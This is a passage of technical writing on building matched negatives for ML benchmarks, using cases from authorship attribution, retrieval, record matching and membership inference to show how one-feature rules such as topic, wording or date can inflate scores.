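Training on random negatives gave the best score on random negatives, 77%, but most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the negative came from the same conversation. In the test data, 55% of the positives and 2% of the random negatives came from the anchor's subreddit. By the formula for the topic rule, picking the comment from the anchor's subreddit would therefore score 76.5% without any attention to style. The model may not have followed that rule, but its score is no reason to think it did anything better.

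The positives, however, could come from any conversation, and only 27% came from the anchor's, while all the same-conversation negatives did. A rule that picks the comment from a different conversation would score 86.5% on that test, so the strictest level has a stronger topic cue than the random level, but in the opposite direction. The models did not seem to use it. A model that had learned to avoid the anchor's topic should do badly on random negatives, because there the positive is more often the comment on that topic. The model trained on same-conversation negatives scored 70% on random negatives, slightly more than on same-conversation ones. Perhaps it is often too hard to tell from a single comment which conversation it came from.

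Training with same-conversation negatives and training with same-subreddit negatives both led to 68% on the hardest test, but a further experiment found a difference between them. Wegmann and colleagues gave each model an anchor sentence and two options: a sentence in the same style with different content, and a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. A model that prioritises style should choose the sentence with different content. The original RoBERTa did so in 5% of cases. Training on triples raised this to 24% with random negatives, 32% with same-subreddit negatives and 42% with same-conversation negatives. The stricter match made the model rely less on content, but even the best version chose the paraphrase more often than not. The researchers also warn that a model could score well here by penalising shared content, so they read this result alongside the others.

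The stricter levels did not reduce the number of triples in this case. Every conversation had at least ten comments, and each of the three levels has 210,000 triples for training and 45,000 for testing. The stricter levels do require a collection of conversations. For other kinds of text, Wegmann and colleagues suggest choosing negatives whose semantic embeddings are close to the anchor's.

Some content cues remain even within a conversation. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person probably didn't write both. Matching comments by conversation also doesn't remove differences unrelated to content. When they grouped comments by their embeddings, one group consisted mostly of comments with curly apostrophes, which hardly occurred in the other groups. The shape of an apostrophe often depends on the writer's phone or keyboard,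 so a model that uses it may be recognising a device. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on whether the test is meant to measure writing style or to identify authors by any means.

### Two sides of one phone call

The reversed topic cue had little effect on the Reddit models but greatly reduced performance on a benchmark of phone calls. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) used transcripts of calls in which strangers talked for up to ten minutes about an assigned topic. A model sees one side of each of two calls, or both sides of the same call, and scores how likely it is that one person spoke on both sides. The AUC compares the scores of same-speaker pairs with those of different-speaker pairs. The researchers removed the first five utterances from each side because speakers often gave their names there,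 which had helped the models.

They built three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs | Number of different-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | two calls, any topics | two calls, any topics | 957 |
| hard | two calls, different topics | two calls, same topic | 985 |
| harder | two calls, different topics | two sides of one call | 558 |

Matching on the assigned topic removed no different-speaker pairs, since many speakers had talked about each topic. But matching on the call removed 43% of them, because each caller has only one partner on a call.

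Models not trained on the transcripts got worse as the levels got stricter. The AUC of a simple measure of word overlap fell from 0.76 at the base level to 0.68 at the hard level and 0.52 at the harder level. An encoder from Wegmann and colleagues, trained with topic control, started lower but barely declined, scoring 0.68, 0.66 and 0.65. SBERT, an encoder built to compare meaning, fell from 0.65 to 0.46 and then to 0.28. The last score is far below chance because SBERT scored the two sides of one call as more similar than one speaker's calls on two topics. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of 0.72.

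Aggazzotti and colleagues trained a small classifier on SBERT embeddings, using pairs from the harder level. Its AUC was 0.935 at that level, the best of any model in the comparison, but 0.530 at the base level. The researchers suspect that the classifier learned to treat shared nouns as a sign of different speakers. At the harder level, an average of 11.2% of nouns overlapped in same-speaker pairs, compared with 20.3% in different-speaker pairs. An even simpler rule, treating a shared topic as a sign of different speakers, would sort every pair correctly at both stricter levels, because same-speaker pairs there never share a topic and different-speaker pairs always do.

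Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, used a more interpretable model on the same pairs. It measures thousands of features of each transcript, such as the frequency of particular words, takes the absolute difference between the two transcripts on each feature, and weights these differences using logistic regression. They trained and tested the model at each level, on transcripts with normal punctuation and on a version without capitals and with little punctuation.

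| Transcripts | Base | Hard | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| with punctuation and capitals | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.893 |
| without | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.862 |

The AUC should not have gone up if the harder level were really harder. The classifier's weights explain the rise. At the two stricter levels, a large difference in the use of content words such as "family" or "computer" counted as evidence that the speaker was the same. Differences in words such as "um" counted as evidence for different speakers, as expected of a model of style. Aggazzotti and Smith conclude that the classifier probably used topic as a clue. Its high score at the harder level is therefore poor evidence that it can recognise a speaker's style when topic is no help.

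A better design takes the negative from the same call as the positive. Suppose Ann talks about pets in one call and holidays in another. If her side of the pets call is the anchor and her side of the holiday call is the positive, the negative should be her partner's side of the holiday call. The positive and negative are then equally far from the anchor's topic, so *p* equals *q* and topic doesn't help to tell them apart. This also saves data, because each positive comes with a negative. The 959 same-speaker pairs would supply 959 negatives, provided that no speaker had the same partner in both calls. The same method works for Reddit, where the evaluator can take both the positive and the negative from one conversation other than the anchor's.

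A negative from the same call may still be too similar. People in conversation tend to adopt each other's manner of speaking, which Aggazzotti and colleagues suggest is one reason untrained models did so badly at the harder level. If Ann's partner picks up her habits during the call, using the partner as the negative removes some of the difference in style that the test is meant to measure. An evaluator can check how much this matters by taking another negative from a different call on the same assigned topic, where Ann had no influence on the speaker.

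Topic may also be part of the intended signal. *Speaker Verification in Agent-Generated Conversations* (2024) tests models on conversations produced by AI agents, again at base, hard and harder levels, and takes the decline in scores as a sign that the models rely on topic. But it also argues that what speakers choose to talk about reflects who they are. That is reasonable when the goal is to identify a character by any available evidence. The argument doesn't apply to the phone calls, because the organisers assigned the topics at random.

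### Two segments of one document

A well-known case of topic as a shortcut is next-sentence prediction, one of the tasks used to train the language model BERT. The model reads two segments of text and decides whether one follows the other. In half the examples the segments are consecutive, and in the other half they come from different documents, so the model can often answer by checking whether the topics match. BERT's developers hoped the task would teach the model how sentences relate to each other, but later researchers found the benefit unreliable and dropped the task.

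Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, suspected that next-sentence prediction was too easy, because topic alone usually gives the answer away and a model already learns to recognise topics from its main training task, filling in missing words. They replaced next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction, in which the positive is still two consecutive segments but the negative is the same two segments in the opposite order. Both contain exactly the same words, so topic, vocabulary and total length can't distinguish them. The method needs no extra data, since swapping any two neighbouring segments produces a negative.

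Lan and colleagues then scored a model trained on each task on the other task as well:

| Training task, in addition to filling in words | Accuracy on next-sentence prediction | Accuracy on sentence-order prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| next-sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| sentence-order prediction | 78.9% | 86.5% |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction did very well on that task but no better than chance at judging the order of segments. The model trained on segment order scored 78.9% on next-sentence prediction, although its training included no pairs of segments from different documents. Lan and colleagues suggest that it could detect that such segments don't fit together.

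They conclude that next-sentence prediction teaches only topic, which is slightly more than the table supports. A model might have learned to recognise neighbours by something finer than topic, such as a name that occurs in both segments, and still be at chance on their order, because swapped segments are still neighbours. To test this, an evaluator could pair segments from distant parts of the same document. If the model labels these pairs as neighbours as often as it does real neighbours, it probably uses only topic.

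Sentence-order prediction also helped a little on other benchmarks. The average score on five language benchmarks was 79.0 with neither task, 79.2 with next-sentence prediction and 80.1 with sentence-order prediction. Sentence-order prediction scored higher than next-sentence prediction on the four benchmarks that require a model to relate pieces of text. It scored slightly lower on the fifth, in which the model identifies the sentiment of a single sentence.

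Tests of coherence extend the idea to whole documents. The evaluator shuffles a document's sentences and checks whether the model scores the original above the shuffled copy. Ten sentences have 3,628,799 other orders, so negatives are plentiful, but most are easy to reject. A random shuffle of ten sentences leaves the opening sentence in place one time in ten, and opening sentences are often recognisable because they introduce people by their full names and rarely begin with "however". A rule that checks only whether the text starts with its real opening would be right about 95% of the time, by the same formula as for topic, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.1. Swapping two neighbouring sentences in the middle of the document makes that rule useless, but it also produces more false negatives, because some neighbours, such as two examples in a list, may read equally well in either order.

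A model can use other cues to infer the order of segments without following the text. Articles tend to give a person's full name before the surname alone, and earlier dates before later ones. Words such as "also" and "finally" seldom begin the first of two segments. Some of these cues are part of coherence, since a text that uses "she" before introducing anyone is harder to follow. But a model that has learned that segments beginning with "also" come second can apply that rule without reading the other segment.

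An evaluator can measure how much accuracy such cues allow by training a partial-input baseline that receives one segment at a time and scores how likely that segment is to come first. If ordering each pair by those scores gave 80% accuracy, most of a result like 86.5% could come from cues within individual segments.

Search tests that take negatives from the positive's document have a similar problem with position, because the passage that answers a query often comes early. Suppose each document has ten paragraphs, the opening paragraph is the positive in 40% of documents, and the evaluator picks the negative at random from the other nine. The opening paragraph is then the negative in about 7% of documents, so a rule that prefers it, and guesses when it is neither the positive nor the negative, scores about 67%. The evaluator can bring the rule down to chance by using the opening paragraph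 as the negative in two thirds of the documents where it isn't the positive. That makes it the negative in 40% of all documents, as often as it is the positive.

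## Negatives that share entities and wording

Two passages on the same topic can still name different things and use different words, and a ranker can exploit either difference. Asked who designed a bridge, it can pick the passage that names the bridge or repeats more of the question, without looking for a designer. To prevent this, the evaluator keeps the names and most of the words the same and changes only the fact, opinion or date that decides the label. Here are invented examples of four common ways to do it:

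| Kept the same | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| the entity, with another attribute | Who designed the Torvik Bridge? | The Torvik Bridge is the work of Ida Moe. | The Torvik Bridge is the longest in the county. |
| the words, with a negation | Which museum can I visit on a Monday? | The glass museum is open on Mondays. | The glass museum is not open on Mondays. |
| the words, with the opposite opinion | The city should close the old airport because the noise keeps families awake. | Residents deserve a quiet night, so the airport has to go. | The city should keep the old airport because the noise keeps nobody awake. |
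| the title, with another year | Winter Harbour, 1987, 102 minutes | Winter Harbour (1987), 1 hr 42 min | Winter Harbour (2011), 1 hr 35 min |

Swapping in a different name would be easier, but the new name might be rarer, and a model could then rank the passages by how familiar the names are. The anchor also needs to be a question that only one passage answers. "Is the glass museum open on Mondays?" would not work, because both passages answer it.

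### Measuring shared wording

The usual measure of overlap between two texts is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the airport example, the anchor and the negative each have 11 distinct words. They share nine and have 13 distinct words between them, so their similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. The positive also has 11 distinct words but shares only "the" and "airport" with the anchor, so its similarity to the anchor is 2/20, or 0.10.

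Jaccard similarity ignores word order and treats "keep" and "keeps" as unrelated. A negation barely lowers it, so the two passages about the glass museum have a similarity of 7/8, or 0.88. It also depends on length. An eight-word query and a document with 100 distinct words can't score above 0.08, so the share of the query's words that appear in the document is more useful for search.

A ranker can use shared words only if positives and negatives differ in how many they share with the anchor. Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025), in *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, measured this difference on a collection of search queries and passages in several languages, leaving out common words such as "the". When query and passages were in the same language, relevant passages shared 0.90 more words with the query, on average, than irrelevant ones. When the languages differed, the gap was only 0.20. Cross-lingual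 search is therefore a natural way to test a ranker with most of the overlap cue removed.

The rerankers that Mao and colleagues tested tended to do better on queries with a larger gap, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 to 0.28 within one language and 0.10 to 0.18 across languages. Queries with a large gap may also be easier for other reasons. They therefore had GPT-5 write 200 English test cases in which only the irrelevant passage contains keywords from the query. They tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of it that they had trained further on search data. One version was trained only on English, and the other two on text in which about half the words had been swapped for translations, which reduces the overlap between queries and passages. They then rewrote each wrongly preferred passage without the shared keywords and checked whether the model now preferred the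 relevant one.

| Further training | Errors in 200 cases | Errors corrected by the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| English | 62 | 31 |
| mixed-language queries | 20 | 6 |
| mixed-language queries and passages | 11 | 5 |

The original model made no errors, so the preference for shared words seems to come from ordinary search training. Mao and colleagues suggest that the trained versions also handled synthetic text less well. They measure bias by the share of errors corrected, but 5 out of 11 is too small a sample to compare with 31 out of 62. The fall from 62 errors to 11 is better evidence that mixed-language training reduces the bias. A second set of rewrites that kept the shared keywords would have shown how many errors disappear after any rewording.

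The training that reduced the bias also worsened ordinary same-language search. The version trained on English had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the version trained on mixed-language queries and passages. (This measure is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.) Mao and colleagues suspect that the mixed text was too incoherent to learn from. Another possible reason is that shared words usually help identify the relevant passage, so a model that relies on them less loses some accuracy when they do.

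### The same entity without the answer

To build same-entity negatives, an evaluator needs to know which sentence contains which fact. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) took this information from Re-DocRED, a dataset of texts whose facts annotators have marked as triples, such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". A template turns this triple into the question "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", with the university as the answer. They kept only questions with a single sentence that names both the entity and the answer. They could then assemble documents from sentences that name both, only the entity, or neither. Each of their tests has 250 questions.

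In one test, both documents open with a sentence about the entity, but only one of the sentences contains the answer. The remaining sentences are the same. On average, Dragon+, one of the better retrievers in the study, scored the document with the answer higher than the other, while Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, scored it lower.

In other tests, both documents contain the answer and differ in one other respect. The retrievers preferred documents that were shorter, gave the answer early, repeated the entity's name or spelled it exactly as the query did. Fayyaz and colleagues report these preferences as *t*-statistics, the mean difference in score divided by its standard error. In one test, the query used a short name, which one document repeated and the other replaced with a longer variant. Dragon+ preferred the exact match, with a *t* of 16.6. Dividing *t* by the square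 root of the number of pairs, 250, gives a mean difference of about 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, Dragon+ prefers the exact match in about 85% of pairs.

The researchers then built pairs in which several of these preferences favor the document without the answer. The negative, which they call a foil, repeats the entity's name twice and adds one sentence that mentions the entity without giving the answer. The positive contains the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated document. All eight models they tested chose the positive in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. When they added a sentence with a false answer to the foil, the retrievers preferred the foil every time.

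A model can detect the answer and still have an accuracy of 0.4%. Suppose a retriever gives a document one extra point for containing the answer and three for being short and literal. It will choose the foil every time, yet it will get every pair right if the two documents are equally short and literal. Dragon+ seems to behave roughly like this, since it favoured the answer when the rest of the document was the same but chose the positive over the foil in only 1.2% of pairs. A negative that beats the positive on a shortcut tests whether the intended signal outweighs that shortcut. To test whether the model detects the signal at all, the evaluator needs a negative that equals the positive on the shortcut. The foil also differs from the positive in length, repetition, position and unrelated text, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

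### The same title with another year

In record matching, a shared title can predict matches so well during training that the model learns to use little else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, found a clear case when they fine-tuned models of three sizes on nine record-matching datasets. In one dataset, which pairs film records from two sources, the share of non-matching pairs with identical titles was 0.5% in the training data, 0.4% in the validation data and 28.7% in the test data, 57 times the training share. In one such pair, both records are titled *From Time to Time* and list the same director. One gives the year as 2012 and the length as 95 minutes, and the other gives 2009 and an hour and 35 minutes. The lengths are equal, so only the year clearly separates the records, although Zhang and colleagues describe both year and length as different.

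They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here are the results for the cross-encoders, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five training runs:

| Parameters | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after rebalancing |
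|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 96.9 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| 4 billion | 81.7 | 99.6 | 89.5 | 98.3 |
| 8 billion | 76.4 | 98.7 | 85.0 | 98.1 |

The larger models still found nearly all the matches but accepted many more false ones. Zhang and colleagues then redistributed the pairs so that those with identical titles made up about 6% of the negatives in both the training and test data. After retraining, the drop disappeared. They conclude that the larger models had relied more heavily on the title. Generative matchers, which generate the word "yes" or "no", declined less on the original data, from 94.0 at the smallest size to 90.0 at the largest.

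Rebalancing changed the test set as well as the training set, so part of the recovery could come from an easier test. About 42% of the pairs in this dataset are matches. If all the matches had identical titles, a rule that accepts every pair with the same title would, by a rough calculation, have an F1 of about 83 on the original test and about 96 on the rebalanced one. The largest cross-encoder's 85.0 on the original test and a score of 98 on the rebalanced test are therefore each only about 2 points above what the title alone would give.

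The precision figures suggest, though, that retraining helped. If nearly all false matches were same-title pairs, the largest model originally accepted about three quarters of the same-title negatives, and the smallest accepted fewer than one in ten. After rebalancing, the largest model accepted at most about a third.

The largest cross-encoder's F1 also varied widely across its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, compared with 0.2 for the smallest. Some runs evidently depended on the title much less than others, but the validation data could not be used to identify them because it contained hardly any same-title negatives either. Evaluators who expect such negatives in practice should include enough of them in the validation data to tell the runs apart.

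### Two queries, two documents and a negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2024) is a benchmark for search models built from 2,556 pairs of documents that differ mainly in a negation. The pairs come from paragraphs that people had edited to change or remove a negation, and crowd workers wrote one query for each version. In one document of a pair, cheaper alloys replaced nickel in coins everywhere except the United States and Canada. In the other, they replaced it everywhere, including those two countries. The two queries are about which countries replaced nickel and which did not.

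Weller and colleagues required each query to have an answer in only one of the two documents, and they banned yes-or-no questions. In trials, workers tended to copy words that occurred only in the correct document, so the researchers banned those words too, which kept models from passing by word matching. Each document is also the positive for one query and the negative for the other, so a model can't pass by preferring documents of a certain length or style.

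A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries. If it guesses, it succeeds half the time on each query and a quarter of the time on both. If it ignores the negation and puts the same document first both times, it gets exactly one query right, so its accuracy is 50% when each query counts separately and 0% under the paired rule. A paired score well below 25% therefore means the model usually keeps the same order for both queries.

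Most models in the original study did this. TF-IDF, a traditional word-matching method, scored 2.0%; the ban on telltale words was meant to keep its score low. No ordinary dense retriever scored above 12%. ColBERT, which compares the query and document word by word, scored 13.0% or 19.7% depending on the version. Cross-encoders scored between 22.4% and 50.6%, and the largest model scored highest.

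Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *Reproducing NevIR* and added language models that read a list of documents and reorder it. These improved on earlier approaches by about 20% but remained below human performance. Fine-tuning on NevIR's training pairs also raises scores, but a model might be learning the patterns of that dataset instead of negation in general. To test this, van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested models on both NevIR and ExcluIR, a dataset of queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Only the cross-encoder's improvement carried over between the two datasets, so much of what the other models had learned was probably specific to the dataset.

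In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed the NevIR documents among other search results and reranked the top 20. They report accuracy for both single queries and pairs, but their scores are not directly comparable with those from the original test. The last column shows what the paired score would be if success on the two queries were independent.

| Ranker | Single queries | Both queries | Both, if independent |
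|---|---|---|---|
| combined scores of three retrievers | 52.3% | 10.8% | 27.4% |
| BGE, a cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, a language model | 77.5% | 59.0% | 60.0% |

The retrievers usually rank the same document higher regardless of the query, so their 52.3% is close to chance but their paired score is far below it. Qwen's figures show almost no such tendency. However, Qwen graded each document from 0 to 4 and gave both documents the same grade in 27% of queries, where the retrievers' scores broke the tie. Those queries contained 61% of the remaining errors.

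Bian and colleagues also trained a simple ranker on only the contrasting pairs. It ordered 56.6% of them correctly, slightly more than the combined retrievers, so it would have scored higher on a test made up only of near-identical pairs. But it was a worse search engine, ranking the right document 92nd on average, compared with fourth for the combined retrievers, because it had not been trained to rank either document in a pair above the rest of the collection.

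Flaws in the data may explain part of the gap between 59% and 100%. Weller and colleagues report that three people ranked ten sampled pairs without a mistake, but even if a quarter of all pairs were flawed, a random sample of ten would contain no flawed pairs about one time in 18. When Bian and colleagues had people review 76 queries from the development data, the reviewers judged 19 to be ties. On such queries, a model can match the official label only by luck or by using a cue that people don't consider relevant.

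### The same words with the opposite opinion

Shared wording is also a poor guide to whether people agree. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) wanted embeddings that predict which statements a participant in an online debate would support. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, they tested existing encoders on data from debates whose participants had written their own opinions and rated other people's statements. The anchor is the participant's text, the positive is a statement they rated higher, and the negative is one they rated lower.

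To create a harder test, GPT-4o rewrote real opinions. For each original opinion, called the anchor, it wrote a positive that expresses the same opinion in different words and a negative that reverses the opinion but keeps most of the wording. One anchor is the opinion that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Its negative changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The sentence-T5-XL encoder gave this negative a similarity of 0.87 to the anchor, and gave the positive only 0.82.

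Blair and colleagues explain such errors by splitting the difference between the two similarities into a part due to opinion and a part due to everything else, mainly topic, style and wording:

$$s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-) = \Delta_{\text{opinion}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}}$$

In ordinary debates, people who agree often use similar words. Agreement and wording therefore both tend to favour the positive, and it is unclear from a good score which one the encoder relies on. In the rewritten triples, wording favours the negative. The researchers prove that if it does so on average, giving wording somewhat less weight always reduces the Bradley–Terry loss. They therefore trained each encoder on a separate set of synthetic triples of this kind.

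| Encoder | Debate data, before → after training | Rewritten triples, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% → 68.6% | 48.3% → 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% → 63.0% | 26.7% → 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% → 61.1% | 6.3% → 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

Before training, the four encoders' scores differed by up to eight points on debate data and up to 42 points on the rewritten triples. The gains on debate data are small but are better evidence that training helped, because those statements come from real people and were not written to follow the pattern of the training triples.

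### Why the positive must vary too

The rewritten triples have their own shortcut. If only the negative shares the anchor's words, a model can pick the right item by choosing the one that shares fewer of them, just as it can choose the off-topic item when only the negatives share the anchor's topic. Blair and colleagues stopped training early, after 46 steps on 750 triples, because longer training would have taught the encoder to penalise shared wording instead of ignoring it.

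They also measured what each side of the triple contributes. For 2,000 anchors, they produced positives and negatives in both close and new wording, which allowed four combinations. The similarities in this table are average Jaccard similarities to the anchor, and the accuracies are for sentence-T5-XL after training on each combination:

| Wording of positive / negative | Similarity of positive / negative | Debate data | Rewritten triples |
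|---|---|---|---|
| new / close | 0.12 / 0.70 | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| close / close | 0.91 / 0.70 | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| new / new | 0.12 / 0.12 | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| close / new | 0.91 / 0.12 | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| no further training | – | 65.2% | 48.3% |

The combination in the first row was best on both tests. Its 79.9% on the rewritten triples is hard to interpret alone, because a model can raise its score there by avoiding shared words. In the second row, the positive shared even more words with the anchor than the negative did, so training did not favor avoiding shared words, yet the encoder still reached 78.9%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than a penalty on overlap, presumably greater sensitivity to opinion. The first row's advantage on debate data, where avoiding shared words should not help, suggests that rewording the positive also contributed.

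A test can use all four combinations in equal numbers. A rule that prefers more overlap will then be right when only the positive has close wording and wrong when only the negative does. It should be at chance in the other two combinations, provided that the positive and negative share equally many words with the anchor. GPT-4o's close positives shared more words with the anchor than its close negatives did (0.91 against 0.70). Replacing a few more words in the positives with synonyms would make the overlap equal.

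In record matching, an identical title becomes a sign of a non-match if every negative has the anchor's exact title but some positives have a subtitle or a different spelling. The evaluator can prevent this by giving the negatives the same mix of exact and altered titles as the positives.

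## Negatives matched on time, past occurrence and popularity

Two items can match in topic, names and wording and still have different histories. Suppose a model must predict whether Ann will message Ben or Carl on Friday, and the right answer is Ben. The model could choose Ben by picking the person she wrote to last, the person she has written to before, or the person who receives the most messages overall. These cues often point to the same person, but if Carl is matched to Ben on only one of them, the model may still be able to use the others.

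| Cue | Rule that uses it | How to match on it |
|---|---|---|
| date | "newer wins" or "older wins" | take both items from the same short period, or measure both after the same length of time |
| past occurrence | "seen before wins" | give positives and negatives the same share of items that have occurred with the anchor before |
| popularity | "more frequent wins" | draw items for the negatives in proportion to how often they occur in the data |

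Membership inference tests are supposed to measure whether a model has seen a text before, so past occurrence isn't a shortcut there. The usual shortcut is the text's date.

### Training texts that are older than the rest

A membership inference method, or "attack", takes a model as the anchor and gives each text a score that should be higher for members (texts in the model's training data) than for non-members. Researchers rarely have a list of a commercial model's training texts, let alone held-out texts from the same sources. They often use texts written before the developer stopped collecting data as members and later texts as non-members, so the two groups differ in age.

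Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how large this difference is in eight published datasets. Their simplest blind baseline extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if all of them fall before a cutoff, since a text seldom mentions specific dates after it was written. Another baseline is a classifier that uses only which words occur in a text, trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest.

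In one of the datasets, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. The date rule identified 52.3% of the members while wrongly accepting 5% of the non-members. The word classifier identified 94.7% at the same error rate. The best published attack, which does query the model, had managed 43.2%. These are the results for the six datasets whose members and non-members differ in date:

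| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

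These datasets also contain cues other than date. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA so that no author appeared in both the training and test data, their classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, so it had also been using names and other features of particular books and authors.

The last two rows show the effect of closer matching. With members from all earlier months, a rule that accepts any paper citing nothing from 2022 or later found 10.6% of the members without a single false positive. With members from February only, the best rule the researchers found looked for words such as "pre-registered" that happened to be more common that month. It found 2.7% of the members, compared with 1% for guessing. Even neighbouring months still differ. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference template, because OpenAI released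 GPT-4 in March and the conference had its deadline then. The one-month match removed most of the cue, but the resulting test covers only one month's papers. The published attack also did little better than guessing on this test.

Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations cannot show whether a model leaks its training data. An attack that scores lower than a blind baseline may still extract some information from the model, but its score could have come entirely from dates and words. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers randomly split the data into training and held-out texts. Apart from chance differences, a random split matches the two groups on date and every other feature, including those nobody has thought of.

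Later benchmarks have the same flaw. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports similar blind tests on newer text datasets and on images, using simple measurements such as texture for the images.

| Dataset | Best published attack (AUC) | Blind baseline (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
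| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

Date can't explain all of these scores, since the image benchmarks also use AI-generated pictures as non-members. WikiMIA-hard and the image benchmark LAION-MI come much closer to passing. On LAION-MI, the blind baseline found 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, about the same as guessing. But Das and colleagues had found 8.9% at the same false positive rate because they used the captions instead of the images.

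### Votes and citations take time to collect

The age of an item also matters when the label comes from a count that grows, such as votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of pairs of comments on the same Reddit post, and the comment with more votes is treated as better. An earlier comment has had more time to collect votes, and its early votes make it more visible to later readers. According to the dataset's card, if the later comment has more votes, it is probably better, since it won despite less exposure, but if the earlier comment has more votes, the reason could be quality or visibility, so the pair gives no usable label.

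The rule makes the labels more trustworthy but creates a timing cue in the opposite direction. The preferred comment is always the later one, so choosing the newer comment gets every pair right. A reward model that sees only the text can't compare posting times directly, but later comments may contain hints such as "as others have said". An evaluator should keep the timestamps out of the input and check how well a response-only baseline does. Another option is to use only comments posted at nearly the same time and accept either order, much as the 12-hour limit did for pairs of tweets, though this leaves fewer pairs.

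Citations have the same problem on a longer timescale. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers has more citations, given their titles, abstracts and publication dates. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar time, but differed clearly in citations.

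Matching papers by publication year is adequate for old papers but loose for recent ones. Suppose citations accumulate at the same steady rate for every paper and are counted at the end of 2025. A paper from the start of January 2024 has had 24 months to collect them and one from the start of December 2024 has had 13, so the older paper has nearly twice as many. For two papers from the same months of 2014, the older one has only 8% more. Counting each paper's citations over the same number of years after publication would remove this difference, and Tong and colleagues' formal definition of impact does this.

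In one example, the two papers appeared a week apart, on 24 and 31 July 2025, yet the model still listed publication date first among its factors. Since the prompt contains both dates, "the older paper wins" is an obvious one-feature rule to test on each set of pairs.

Training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking (81.6%). A prediction counts only if the model picks the same paper after the two swap places, so guessing scores 25% and always picking the first paper scores 0%, as with the paired queries in NevIR. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after, so much of its gain must have come from learning to answer consistently.

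Tong and colleagues also tested stricter matches. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. In another set of 245 pairs, they matched the papers on topic by comparing embeddings. Training had raised two models' scores by 19.2 and 13.0 points on the main test, and it raised them by between 8.3 and 11.8 points on these sets, so the models learned something beyond author, quarter and broad topic. The smaller gains are consistent with the models also having learned to use those cues, but the pairs differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show how much they relied on them.

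### The same number of seconds into a task

Elapsed time can also be a shortcut within a single recording. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) studies assistants that watch a person cook or repair something and decide every few seconds whether the current step is complete and whether a mistake has occurred. One baseline is a timer that ignores the video, raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. On one benchmark, it reached an F1 score of 0.373 for mistakes, while no published result was above 0.27. The timer is useless as an assistant because it confirmed none of the steps at the right time, but its result shows that a system can get a competitive score for mistakes without using the video.

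The usual check on one-feature rules could easily have missed this, because on a second benchmark elapsed time predicted the right answer at a single moment with an AUC of only about 0.52. The timer benefits because both benchmarks score a whole step and accept an alert within 15 seconds of the annotated moment, so a rule only needs to choose one roughly suitable time for its alert. Evaluators should therefore score blind rules with the benchmark's full scoring procedure as well as on individual pairs.

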